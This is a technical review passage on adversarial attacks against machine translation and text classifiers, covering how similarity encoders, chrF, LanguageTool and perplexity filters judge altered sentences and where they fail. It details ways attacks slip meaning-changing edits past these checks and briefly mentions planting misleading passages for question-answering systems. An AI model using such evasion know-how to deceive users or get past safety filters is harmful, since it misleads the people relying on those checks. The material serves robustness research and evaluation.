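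### How well the scores match human ratings

Michel and colleagues found that chrF matched human ratings better than BLEU or METEOR did. They used the following scale for their 900 French sentence pairs.

| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning |
| 2 | Some key information differs |
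| 3 | Same key information, different details |
| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, with some unnatural expressions |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed |

Two people rated each pair, and a third resolved any disagreement. The 900 pairs were divided equally among the Unconstrained, kNN and CharSwap attacks, and among sentences with one, two and three substitutions.

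chrF's overall correlation of 0.59 with these ratings doesn't come only from recognising that more edits do more harm, because the correlation remains when the number of edits is fixed. It was 0.49 for one substitution, 0.59 for two and 0.56 for three. It was lowest for single substitutions, where a filter has the least to go on and must tell a good replacement from a bad one.

Michel and colleagues also report that 90 per cent of the pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF score above 78 out of 100. A threshold of 78 would therefore keep most of the good examples, but we can't tell from this figure how many bad ones it would also keep. There could be many, because with three substitutions per sentence, the kNN attack's average chrF score for French was about 78, and even the Unconstrained attack averaged between 73 and 74 against word-based systems.

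The most often cited figures for sentence encoders come from the STS benchmark. Morris and colleagues give a correlation with human ratings of 0.782 for USE and 0.865 for BERT tuned on similarity. These figures do not show that encoders are much better than chrF at judging altered sentences, because the tests are too different. STS pairs are English sentences from sources such as headlines and image captions, and they range from unrelated to equivalent, whereas Michel and colleagues' pairs are French sentences that differ in at most three places. An encoder can get a high correlation on STS by separating sentences about different things, which is of little use when both sentences in every pair are about the same thing. Neither study tested the encoders on the French pairs.

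The 0.865 for BERT comes from the original BERT paper, where the model reads both sentences together and can compare them word by word. The filter encodes each sentence separately, so its encoder isn't quite the model that scored 0.865.

Human ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so they ask raters whether the changes preserve the meaning. Michel and colleagues ask how similar the sentences are in meaning and define each level of the scale. Sadrizadeh and colleagues asked volunteers to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that "The sentence is similar to the reference text", which is close to what Morris and colleagues warn against. TransFool's sentences averaged 67.8, a score defined in the instructions as roughly equivalent, with some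 details possibly different. The average left out sentences on which the two raters differed by 30 points or more, which may well have been the hardest to judge.

### Small edits in long sentences

A single changed name, number or negation may hardly affect an encoder's score, and a simplified model shows why. Suppose that an encoder adds up the vectors of a sentence's n words, that each vector has length 1, and that different words are at right angles. If an attack replaces one word with another at a cosine similarity of s, the similarity of the two sentences is

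$$\frac{n - 1 + s}{n}$$

When one word of an n-word sentence is replaced, the score is (n − 1 + s)/n, where s is the similarity between the old and new words. Even if the two words are unrelated (s = 0), the score is 0.90 for ten words, 0.95 for twenty and 0.98 for fifty. With s = 0.5, it is 0.98 for 25 words. Adding "not" to a twenty-word sentence would give a score of about 0.976.

Real encoders are more complex, because replacing one word also changes the vectors of the others. But the word vectors in a sentence are rarely at right angles, which makes the score even less sensitive to a replacement. If every pair of different words has a cosine of 0.2, replacing one word in twenty with an unrelated one lowers the score only to 0.992.

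TextFooler's window reduces the effect of text length. In the simple model, an unrelated replacement scores 0.933 in a 15-word window and 0.974 in a 38-word news item, though even 0.933 would pass TextFooler's threshold. Chiang and Lee similarly found that USE gave higher similarities for whole texts than for windows.

TextFooler's published output contains many such changes, all of which passed both its filters. In Chiang and Lee's examples from news stories, patients in Singapore become patients in Malaysia, the United States becomes the United Nations, and a 10 million dollar prize becomes a 10 billion dollar one. Counter-fitting didn't prevent these swaps, presumably because the swapped words aren't antonyms. Morris and colleagues give an example closer to negation, in which a film described as "hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable".

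These examples come from attacks on classifiers, but TransFool's replacement of "Oregon" with "Quebec" is the same kind of edit.

### Testing the filters on valid and invalid substitutions

Chiang and Lee tested the filters directly by making substitutions of known types. They took news stories that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT classifier and collected several kinds of replacement for the words it had changed. They counted only WordNet synonyms in the matching sense as valid. The invalid replacements were synonyms in a different sense, antonyms, other forms of the same word, and random words.

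For the word-level filter, Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space separates valid replacements from each invalid type. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision (the share of accepted replacements that are valid) against recall (the share of valid replacements that the filter accepts) as the threshold changes. A perfect filter scores 1, and they give 0.5 as the score for guessing.

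| Valid synonyms against | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Rare random words | 0.919 |
| Common random words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a different sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at removing antonyms and unrelated words, but does little better than chance at removing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. It does worse than chance at removing other forms of the same word, because "vote" and "voted" are usually closer together than "vote" and a true synonym. Raising the threshold therefore removes synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number.

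This bias is a particular problem for translation, because an edit such as "film" to "films" scores as an excellent substitution even though it makes the reference translation slightly less accurate. A strict filter is most likely to keep edits of this kind.

The test of USE replaced between one and ten words in each story with words of a single type, and measured the similarity in the 15-word window after each replacement. More replacements lowered the similarity, but the type of replacement made little difference. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and words that fit the wrong sense scored about as high as those that fit the right one. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often use thresholds of 0.85 or lower.

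If each type of substitution had a narrow range of scores, a threshold could separate the types even when their averages were close. Chiang and Lee therefore also plotted the full distributions for one and for eight replacements. The types' scores overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate valid substitutions from invalid ones.

They repeated the test with four other encoders. Two small models tuned on the STS benchmark, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, were better on average at separating antonyms from synonyms, though DistilBERT still didn't separate the right sense from the wrong one very well. Two highly ranked general encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, showed nearly the same weakness as USE. A better general encoder is evidently not always a better filter, since MiniLM had trained on a billion text pairs, while the library that hosts the tuned DistilBERT marks it as deprecated for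 its low-quality sentence vectors.

The standard is strict, which makes the filters look somewhat worse than they are. A replacement can preserve the meaning of a sentence without being a WordNet synonym, and a program rather than a person assigned each word's sense. The standard can also be too lenient because, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge, a synonym in the right sense may not fit the words around it. These uncertainties matter most for the comparison between senses and hardly affect the results for antonyms and random words, which almost always change the meaning.

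John Morris had earlier attacked sentence encoders by replacing words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score as high as possible. Chiang and Lee's test is closer to the way attacks use encoders, because it changes only words that TextFooler had changed. They recommend running this kind of test on any filter before relying on it, and suggest using encoders designed to detect small edits, such as DiffCSE. All the encoders they tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show how newer ones would perform.

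### When similarity metrics disagree

Metrics with different blind spots can also rank attacks differently, as they did with TransFool and kNN on mBART50. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report these average similarities between original and altered English sentences.

| Target language and attack | USE | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French: TransFool | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| French: kNN | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
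| French: Seq2Sick | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| German: TransFool | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| German: kNN | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| German: Seq2Sick | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Seq2Sick's ranking also depends on the metric. For French, it is slightly ahead of kNN on BERTScore but 0.10 behind on USE. Against Marian, the other system, TransFool scores best on all three metrics.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that TransFool preserves meaning better, partly because BERTScore and BLEURT-20 agree well with human judgments. But that agreement comes from more general tests, and the gaps between TransFool and kNN are small. The scores may also reflect different faults. In an attack on Marian, kNN changed the sentence about Oregon to "Theve eager is Oregon, C aren enlisting 5,000 drivers in theau's biggest experiment". This is badly broken English but keeps the state, the number of drivers and the experiment,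 whereas TransFool's version is fluent but names the wrong place.

The purpose determines which of the two sentences is closer to the original. On Michel and colleagues' scale, a rater could give the kNN sentence a 0 if they considered it meaningless, or a 3 or 4 if they could work out what it said. TransFool's sentence would probably get a 2, since the name is key information. A single similarity score cannot distinguish broken language from a changed fact, although only the changed fact makes the old reference wrong.

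### Filters for other source languages

Chiang and Lee tested only English, and the attacks that Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared all alter English sentences. Adapting a filter to another language requires new data as well as an adjusted threshold. Counter-fitting needs lists of synonyms and antonyms in that language, and a sentence encoder needs suitable training data, preferably including human similarity ratings.

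Michel and colleagues found that METEOR, whose synonym lists are better for English than for French, matched human ratings about as well as chrF did in English but significantly less well in French. The French set also contained misspelled words, which METEOR handles poorly, so the missing synonyms may not explain the whole gap. chrF needs no dictionary or training data and works the same way in any language, but it scores an antonym as high as a synonym with the same number of matching letters.

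Chiang and Lee expect attacks that use these filters in other languages to have the same problems, but say that confirming this would take human evaluation in each language.

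## Grammar checkers and language models as filters for fluency

A sentence encoder's similarity score doesn't distinguish poor fluency from changed facts, so many attacks test fluency separately. They use either a grammar checker, which looks for known kinds of error, or a language model, which estimates how probable the wording is. Bad grammar alone rarely makes the original sentence's reference translation wrong. Fluency matters more for keeping the test realistic, because a translation fault is less serious if it appears only in sentences nobody would write.

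### How LanguageTool finds errors

LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, splits a text into words, labels each word with its part of speech and searches for patterns that people have written. An example rule in LanguageTool's *Development overview* matches "bed" or "bat" followed by "English" or "attitude", as in "Sorry for my bed English", and suggests "bad". Patterns can also refer to parts of speech, so one rule can cover thousands of verbs. The rules describe only errors, so a sentence that matches no pattern passes, however strange it is.

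Morris and colleagues list two further components: statistics that detect uncommon word sequences, and a language model that detects commonly confused words. LanguageTool's *Finding errors using n-gram data* illustrates the check for confused words with "This is there last chance to escape". The program looks up the probabilities of "This is there", "is there last" and "there last chance" in a large collection of word sequences from Google. It then replaces "there" with "their", looks up the new sequences, and reports an error if they are more probable.

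The alternative word must be more probable than the original by a set factor, often between 10 and 10 million. With a higher factor, the checker gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. In a sample test in LanguageTool's *Adding n-gram data rules*, raising the factor from 10 to 1,000 reduced false alarms from 5 to 2 and increased missed errors from 11 to 42.

The data for LanguageTool's check for confused words take up about 8 gigabytes, and users have to download them separately. TextAttack, the library that Morris and colleagues used to build their stricter attack, passes only a language code to LanguageTool, so its grammar filter probably runs without this check.

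### Counting errors before and after a change

An attack doesn't need error-free text, only text with no more errors than the original. If E(x) is the number of problems that LanguageTool reports in x, TextAttack's filter accepts the altered text when

$$E(x') - E(x) \le \tau$$

where the threshold τ is 0 unless the user changes it. If the original has two errors and the altered version has three, the filter rejects the change. Subtracting the original's errors is sensible because people make mistakes too, and because a false alarm that occurs in both versions cancels out.

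The subtraction can also hide a new error. If the attack replaces a misspelled word with the wrong form of a verb, the total number of errors stays the same. The filter gives every problem equal weight, although LanguageTool reports wordiness and misplaced spaces as well as bad grammar. Misspellings count too, so a threshold of 0 would reject most attacks that work by adding typos.

### Errors in the output of two attacks on classifiers

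Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on the output of TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words in English text to fool classifiers. The altered text had more errors than the original in 50 per cent of TextFooler's examples and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's.

TextFooler's rate was 61 per cent for Yelp reviews and 53 per cent for long film reviews from IMDB, but 28 per cent for single sentences from film reviews. The attack has more words to change in a long review, and therefore more chances to introduce grammatical errors.

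Many of the errors are of kinds that people rarely make. The following counts cover 3,115 examples from the two attacks.

| Error | In the originals | In the altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | 25 | 328 |
| "A" or "an" before a plural | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 |
| Pronoun directly before an "-ing" form, as in "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
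| Third-person verb after words such as "they" | 7 | 78 |

One altered review reads "a grates, lanky flick", where the original had "A grating, emaciated flick". LanguageTool treated "grates" as a plural noun and suggested "a grate", although the attack had replaced an adjective with a verb. This misdiagnosis doesn't affect a filter that only counts errors. Another altered review contains "i can't compares friday after next to them". This error probably arose because, as Chiang and Lee found, a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space include other forms of the same word.

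Morris and colleagues then added LanguageTool to every step of TextFooler's search, and the share of examples with added errors fell to zero. This was guaranteed, because LanguageTool both filtered the examples and counted the errors. The filter hindered the attack only slightly, since removing it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

### What the checker misses

"No added errors" means no added errors that LanguageTool can detect. *Using human judgments to examine the validity of automated grammar* (Crossley, Bradfield and Bustamante, 2019) compared an older version of the program with human coding of errors in student essays. Most of the problems it flagged were real, but it missed many others, especially in punctuation.

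An attack may produce a higher share of undetectable errors than students do. When the filter runs during the search, the attack tries replacements until one passes, which favours errors that no rule covers. For example, in a sentence that began "missteps take what was otherwise a fascinating, riveting story", TextFooler replaced the second verb, "send", with "dispatched". The new verb no longer matches "take", but the two are too far apart for a pattern covering a few neighbouring words to catch the mismatch.

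The format of the text also affects how well a grammar checker works. The single-sentence film reviews are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, and Morris and colleagues note that LanguageTool has difficulty parsing some of them. In the "compares" example, the film title *Friday After Next* looks like three ordinary words. A stray space before a comma does little harm, because it occurs in both versions and cancels out. But if LanguageTool parses a sentence wrongly, it may miss a new error, so the 28 per cent for these reviews could be too low. This should be less of a problem with the news sentences in translation tests, which have normal capitals and punctuation.

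Coverage also differs greatly between languages. LanguageTool (2025) lists the following numbers for version 6.6.

| Language | Hand-written pattern rules | Pairs of confused words |
|---|---|---|
| French | 6,984 | 15 |
| English | 6,074 | 686 |
| German | 5,224 | 48 |
| Chinese | 1,863 | 0 |
| Japanese | 735 | 0 |
| Italian | 141 | 0 |
| Swedish | 32 | 0 |

The number of rules is only a rough guide to quality, but passing 32 rules in Swedish is clearly weaker evidence of fluency than passing about 6,000 in English. LanguageTool also has no spell checker for Chinese or Japanese. A translation attack alters the source sentence, so how much the filter can detect depends on the source language. Sadrizadeh and colleagues altered English sentences and found that fewer attacks succeeded as they allowed fewer added errors. The same filter would be less informative for the attacks by Zhang and colleagues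 and by Zou and colleagues, which altered Chinese sentences.

Even a perfect grammar checker would accept a change of meaning that leaves the sentence grammatical. For example, it would accept both "The most eager is Oregon" and "The most eager is Quebec".

### Language models as an alternative

A language model needs no hand-written rules, and it gives a graded score instead of a count of errors. An attack can use one to propose replacement words, as AdvGen and WSLS do, or to compute a fluency term in its objective, as TransFool does.

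Some evidence suggests that proposing words this way helps. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared attacks on mBART50 for English–French, WSLS changed more of the tokens than kNN (31 per cent compared with 23 per cent), but its average perplexity was much lower (214 compared with 384). WSLS also uses a parser to remove ungrammatical candidates, so the language model may not account for all of the difference.

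Attacks can also use a language model to reject improbable replacements. One filter in TextAttack uses GPT-2 to compare the probabilities of the old and new words, given the words before them. The user sets the maximum difference between their log probabilities. A maximum of 2, for instance, would allow a replacement up to about seven times less probable than the original word.

This filter checks only the changed words, so it can miss an error later in the sentence. For example, if an attack changes "The film makes a good point" to "The films makes a good point", the filter can miss the agreement error because "films" is a reasonable word after "The" and the filter doesn't check "makes".

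TextAttack also includes a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. This filter compares the number of acceptable sentences before and after the attack. When the input is a single sentence, as it often is in translation, the count can only be 0 or 1. If the classifier labels the original unacceptable, the count starts at 0 and cannot fall, so the filter won't block any change, however ungrammatical.

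A cut-off on the perplexity of the whole sentence avoids both problems, but it is less sensitive to a single bad word in a long sentence. If one word in a sentence of n words becomes 1,000 times less probable and the others stay the same, the perplexity is multiplied by

$$1000^{1/n}$$

Replacing one word with another that is about 1,000 times less probable under the language model doubles the perplexity of a ten-word sentence, but raises it by only 41 per cent for twenty words and 15 per cent for fifty. In practice the increase is often larger, because a strange word makes the words after it harder to predict.

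The perplexity score also depends on which model computes it. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which tests whether prompts can provoke toxic answers, uses a simple model of five-word sequences trained on English novels, because large language models learn from a mixture of languages, slang and program code that can distort their scores for English. The simple model would probably assign very low probabilities to the names in a news report, so a cut-off chosen for one model can't be transferred to another.

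### Perplexity of successful attacks on translation

In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' tests on Marian English–French, Seq2Sick succeeded on only 27 per cent of sentences. Its outputs had an average perplexity of 175, but the many failed attempts lowered that figure, and a fluency filter only needs to catch the successful ones. Those averaged 649, compared with 747 for kNN and 230 for TransFool.

The same pattern appears in the other tests.

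| System and target language | TransFool: all | TransFool: successes | kNN: all | kNN: successes | Seq2Sick: all | Seq2Sick: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, German | 166 | 192 | 442 | 675 | 290 | 660 |
| Marian, Chinese | 102 | 112 | 180 | 355 | 162 | 437 |
| mBART50, French | 121 | 165 | 336 | 692 | 152 | 557 |
| mBART50, German | 135 | 170 | 375 | 575 | 266 | 612 |
| mBART50, Chinese | 75 | 99 | 160 | 296 | 105 | 293 |

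For mBART50 and French, the averages for TransFool and Seq2Sick differ by 31 points over all attempts and by 392 among successful ones. A cut-off of 300 would probably remove most of Seq2Sick's successful French examples and keep most of TransFool's, although the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

(These can't be ordinary averages. For Marian English–French, 27 per cent of 649 is already 175, which would leave the failed attempts with a perplexity close to zero, and perplexity is never below 1. Sadrizadeh and colleagues may have averaged the logarithms instead.)

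The comparison somewhat favours TransFool, because its objective rewards low perplexity under a model with GPT-2's architecture, and a larger GPT-2 scores the sentences. But human raters also found TransFool's sentences the most fluent of the three attacks, giving them an average of 66.4 out of 100. Sadrizadeh and colleagues say this leaves room for improvement.

### Why probable wording can be unfaithful

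Perplexity is calculated from the altered sentence alone, so it does not measure whether the meaning has changed. Common words in common combinations lower it. Suppose a twenty-word sentence has a perplexity of 100 and contains a rare place name with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If an attack replaces the name with that of a better-known place, with a probability of 1 in 100, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity falls to about 71. The false sentence then scores better than the original. A correct but unusual synonym would raise the perplexity.

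*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends perplexity only as a supporting measure, since a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) shows that a perplexity filter can fail badly, though it tests a different setting, in which an attack plants misleading passages among the documents that a question-answering system consults.

The study reports the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 means perplexity is no better than guessing at telling them apart. The probability was 0.55 on one general set of questions and 0.76 on another. On financial questions it was 0.20, because the adversarial passages had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1. A filter that rejected passages with high perplexity missed every adversarial passage in the financial set.

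### Asking a language model to judge fluency

Some recent studies ask a large language model for a rating instead of calculating perplexity. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on document search, has a GPT model rate the fluency of each adversarial text from 1 to 5. The prompt tells the model to ignore both the text's meaning and whether it is an attack.

It is uncertain whether a model can follow that instruction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that language models used as judges often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and that small changes to a text can manipulate their ratings. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports more encouraging results, in which a model and human raters agreed reasonably well on fluency. However, they rated text generated by language models, not sentences altered by an attack.

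Judging grammar may be harder than judging general fluency. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that language models were close to chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, even in languages that most of them translated well. They missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences, and missed errors are also LanguageTool's main weakness.

This does not show that LanguageTool would be the better filter. *M-GATE* tests subtle errors that an educated native speaker would notice, while attacks often produce obvious ones such as "they does". None of these studies tests a rule-based checker and a language model on the same adversarial sentences and compares both with human judgments. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) reports both perplexity and grammar-checker counts, but for the responses of a model that an attacker has tampered with, and it treats them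 as measures of different things.

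## How thresholds matched to human judgment change attack success

Morris and colleagues ran the most thorough test of stricter filters, though they attacked English text classifiers, not translation systems. They asked people which changes preserve meaning, set the filters' thresholds to match the answers, and reran an existing attack. Its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 15. This shows how much a success rate can depend on the filters, but the size of the fall doesn't carry over to translation, because success here means changing a predicted label.

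### How people rated two attacks

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and listed preserving meaning and grammar among its advantages. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. It then replaces words, starting with the most important, with neighbours in the counter-fitted space until the label changes. GeneticAttack has the same aims but keeps a population of altered texts, changes a random word in each, and recombines the most damaging ones.

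Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on long film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews and single-sentence film reviews (MR). They ran GeneticAttack against an LSTM, an older type of network. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly chose 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning."

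On the crowdsourcing site's ready-made form, raters judge similarity rather than whether the meaning is preserved, which favours attacks that change only a few words. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the 13 words in the full sentence stayed the same, so a rater could reasonably call the two versions similar but could hardly agree that the meaning was preserved.

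Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average rating of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "Not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten raters gave the most common answer, so scores for single examples are rough, but the averages should be fairly reliable. The gap between the attacks is harder to interpret because they targeted different models. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler scored higher because it also filters with a sentence encoder.

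In a separate test, people read a shuffled mix of original and altered MR reviews and judged which a computer had changed. They were right 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They identified 57 per cent of the reviews TextFooler had altered and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the originals.

### Choosing the thresholds

To set the threshold for the word filter, Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and chose a minimum of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler.

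Using the stricter word filter, the researchers generated examples at minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples per threshold, and the average rating reached "Agree" at 0.98.

The 0.98 sentence threshold applies to the tuned BERT encoder, not to the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), so it isn't comparable with TextFooler's sentence threshold of 0.878. It also depends on the word filter, and would probably let through worse examples if the minimum word similarity were 0.5.

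An average of 4 also doesn't mean that every example reaches the required 4, since half the examples could score 5 and the other half 3.

### Results with the stricter filters

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but applies the two new thresholds and LanguageTool at every step. Morris and colleagues also tested it on SNLI and MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, but they collected no human ratings for either dataset.

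| Measure | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success: TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning (1–5): TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning (1–5): TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

Morris and colleagues chose the sentence threshold to produce meaning ratings of about 4, so those ratings don't independently confirm that the filters work. The guessing test is better evidence because nobody tuned the filters to it. With the stricter filters, people's accuracy at spotting altered MR reviews fell from 69.2 to 58.8 per cent, so the changes were harder to notice but still detectable.

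Morris and colleagues also print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one. In the review where TFAdjusted succeeded, TextFooler changed "bits" in the phrase "some clever bits" to "smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "traits", which is closer in meaning, though still not a good match.

### The effect of each filter

To see which filter blocked the most attacks, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time and ran TFAdjusted again.

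| Filters in use | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence encoder | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word filter | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word filter matters most on every dataset. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler (85.0 per cent), even though it still had to pass the 0.98 sentence threshold and the grammar checker. This is probably because IMDB reviews are long, so a single bad substitution hardly changes the vector of the whole text. Length can't be the only factor, because the success rate without the word filter was also high on MNLI.

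These figures measure how much each filter obstructs the attack, not how much meaning it preserves. Nobody rated the examples from the three reduced versions. A filter could block many attacks by rejecting good substitutions along with bad ones, and Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that the word filter does this to some extent.

### Comparing searches under equal filters

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than GeneticAttack had achieved. TextFooler had a better-performing search or benefited from its looser word filter, or both. To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same filters, against BERT on MR.

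| Filters | TextFooler's search: success | TextFooler's search: queries | Genetic search: success | Genetic search: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The ranking reverses, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser filters. Under the strict filters, the gap of 1.4 points on 1,000 reviews could easily be chance. The gap under the loose filters is less likely to be chance, but TextFooler scores 86.6 per cent on the same dataset in the main results, so separate runs may differ by several points. Changing the filters moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

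Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended the comparison to more searches, three sources of replacement words and two types of classifier. The genetic search beat TextFooler's in 14 of 15 tests, but beam search with a beam width of eight did at least as well as the genetic search in 14 of the 15, usually with fewer queries. The genetic search's advantage over TextFooler's therefore mainly shows that TextFooler's search gives up some success for speed, and is little reason to choose the genetic algorithm.

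### What a failed search proves

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. They leave open how BERT would handle faithful paraphrases. Even the claim about synonym attacks needs some care, because a failed attack shows only that a particular search found no adversarial example among the texts its filters allowed. A valid one might exist among allowed texts that the search didn't cover, texts that the filters wrongly rejected, or texts that the attack can't construct.

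An attack rarely tries every allowed text. If each of W words has T permitted replacements, then, as Yoo and colleagues calculate, the number of possible altered texts is

$$(T + 1)^W - 1$$

If an attack can keep each of 20 words or swap it for one of five replacements, it can produce about 3.7 quadrillion texts. Strict filters shrink this number quickly. A sentence with one permitted replacement for each of five words has only 31 altered versions.

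On short reviews, TFAdjusted probably had few replacements left to test. It used an average of 27 queries per MR review. The reviews average 20 words, and TextFooler's ranking takes one query per word, so only about seven queries tested replacements. The genetic search used over 4,000 queries and succeeded on only 1.4 per cent more reviews. For these texts, a failed search is fairly good evidence that no successful attack could pass the filters.

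Longer texts give attacks more room to succeed. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews by replacing words with their neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, requiring word similarity and BERTScore to each be at least 0.9. TextFooler's search succeeded on 33.7 per cent of reviews. Particle swarm optimisation, a population-based search, succeeded on 47.2 per cent but needed about 20,000 queries per success, compared with 189 for TextFooler. A classifier may therefore be less robust than a search using few queries suggests.

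The source of the replacement words matters even more. On MR, the searches succeeded on 17.0 to 21.8 per cent of reviews with counter-fitted neighbours and on 53.4 to 65.8 per cent with WordNet synonyms. The extra successes may not be valid, because the WordNet attacks had no word-similarity filter, and Chiang and Lee found that most WordNet replacements in a similar attack were synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. Neither range cleanly measures how often BERT fails on changes that preserve meaning.

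Filters can also reject good examples. In one of the ten printed reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". This is a reasonable substitute, but TFAdjusted failed on the same review, so its filters evidently rejected the change. Some of TFAdjusted's successes could also change the meaning, since an average rating of 4 doesn't rule this out. Its 10.6 per cent success rate on MR is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true rate.

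### Human ratings of individual substitutions

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue more strongly for robustness in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people rate single-word substitutions from four attacks on BERT, using news stories and Yelp reviews. Raters saw the changed word in a short passage and scored how well the change preserved the passage's meaning, from 1 to 7. Five people rated each of 100 passages per attack.

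| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Rated above 5 ("Somewhat Agree") |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE came last despite having the highest sentence threshold of the four. It takes its candidates from a masked language model and doesn't filter them by word similarity.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every change in a text is valid. If p is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful examples with i changed words, the estimate is

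$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,p^{\,i}$$

where N is the largest number of changes allowed. For TextFooler, p is 0.24, so an example with one change has a 24 per cent chance of being valid. The chance drops to 5.8 per cent for two changes and 1.4 per cent for three. Overall, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4 per cent of TextFooler's successful examples preserve meaning, and about 1 per cent of BAE's.

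The formula assumes that the changes in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate optimistic, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But valid substitutions may cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms, and then the estimate would be too low. Suppose substitutions are valid 48 per cent of the time in half the texts and never in the other half. The average is still 24 per cent, but 11.5 per cent of the examples with two changes would be fully valid, twice what the formula gives.

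The 4 per cent estimate is stronger evidence that TextFooler's reported success rate is inflated than that BERT handles synonyms well. TextFooler succeeded on 85 to 90 per cent of the texts, so if 4 per cent of those successes were valid, it found valid adversarial examples for 3 or 4 per cent of the texts. An attack designed to find valid examples might find more, so the estimate doesn't show that BERT is robust.

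### The same threshold, measured from a different text

Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in TextFooler's sentence filter, which, like BAE's, compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. Chiang and Lee describe this only for BAE, so the loophole may depend on the software version. Hauser and colleagues changed the filter to compare with the original, then raised the thresholds, keeping USE as the encoder.

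| Minimum similarity: words, sentences | Compared with | News stories | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.878 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5, 0.878 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7, 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7, 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8, 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Closing the loophole cut the success rate on news stories by 60 percentage points without any change to the thresholds. The original sentence filter had very little effect, since removing it raised the success rate only to 88.8 per cent on news stories and 91.4 per cent on Yelp.

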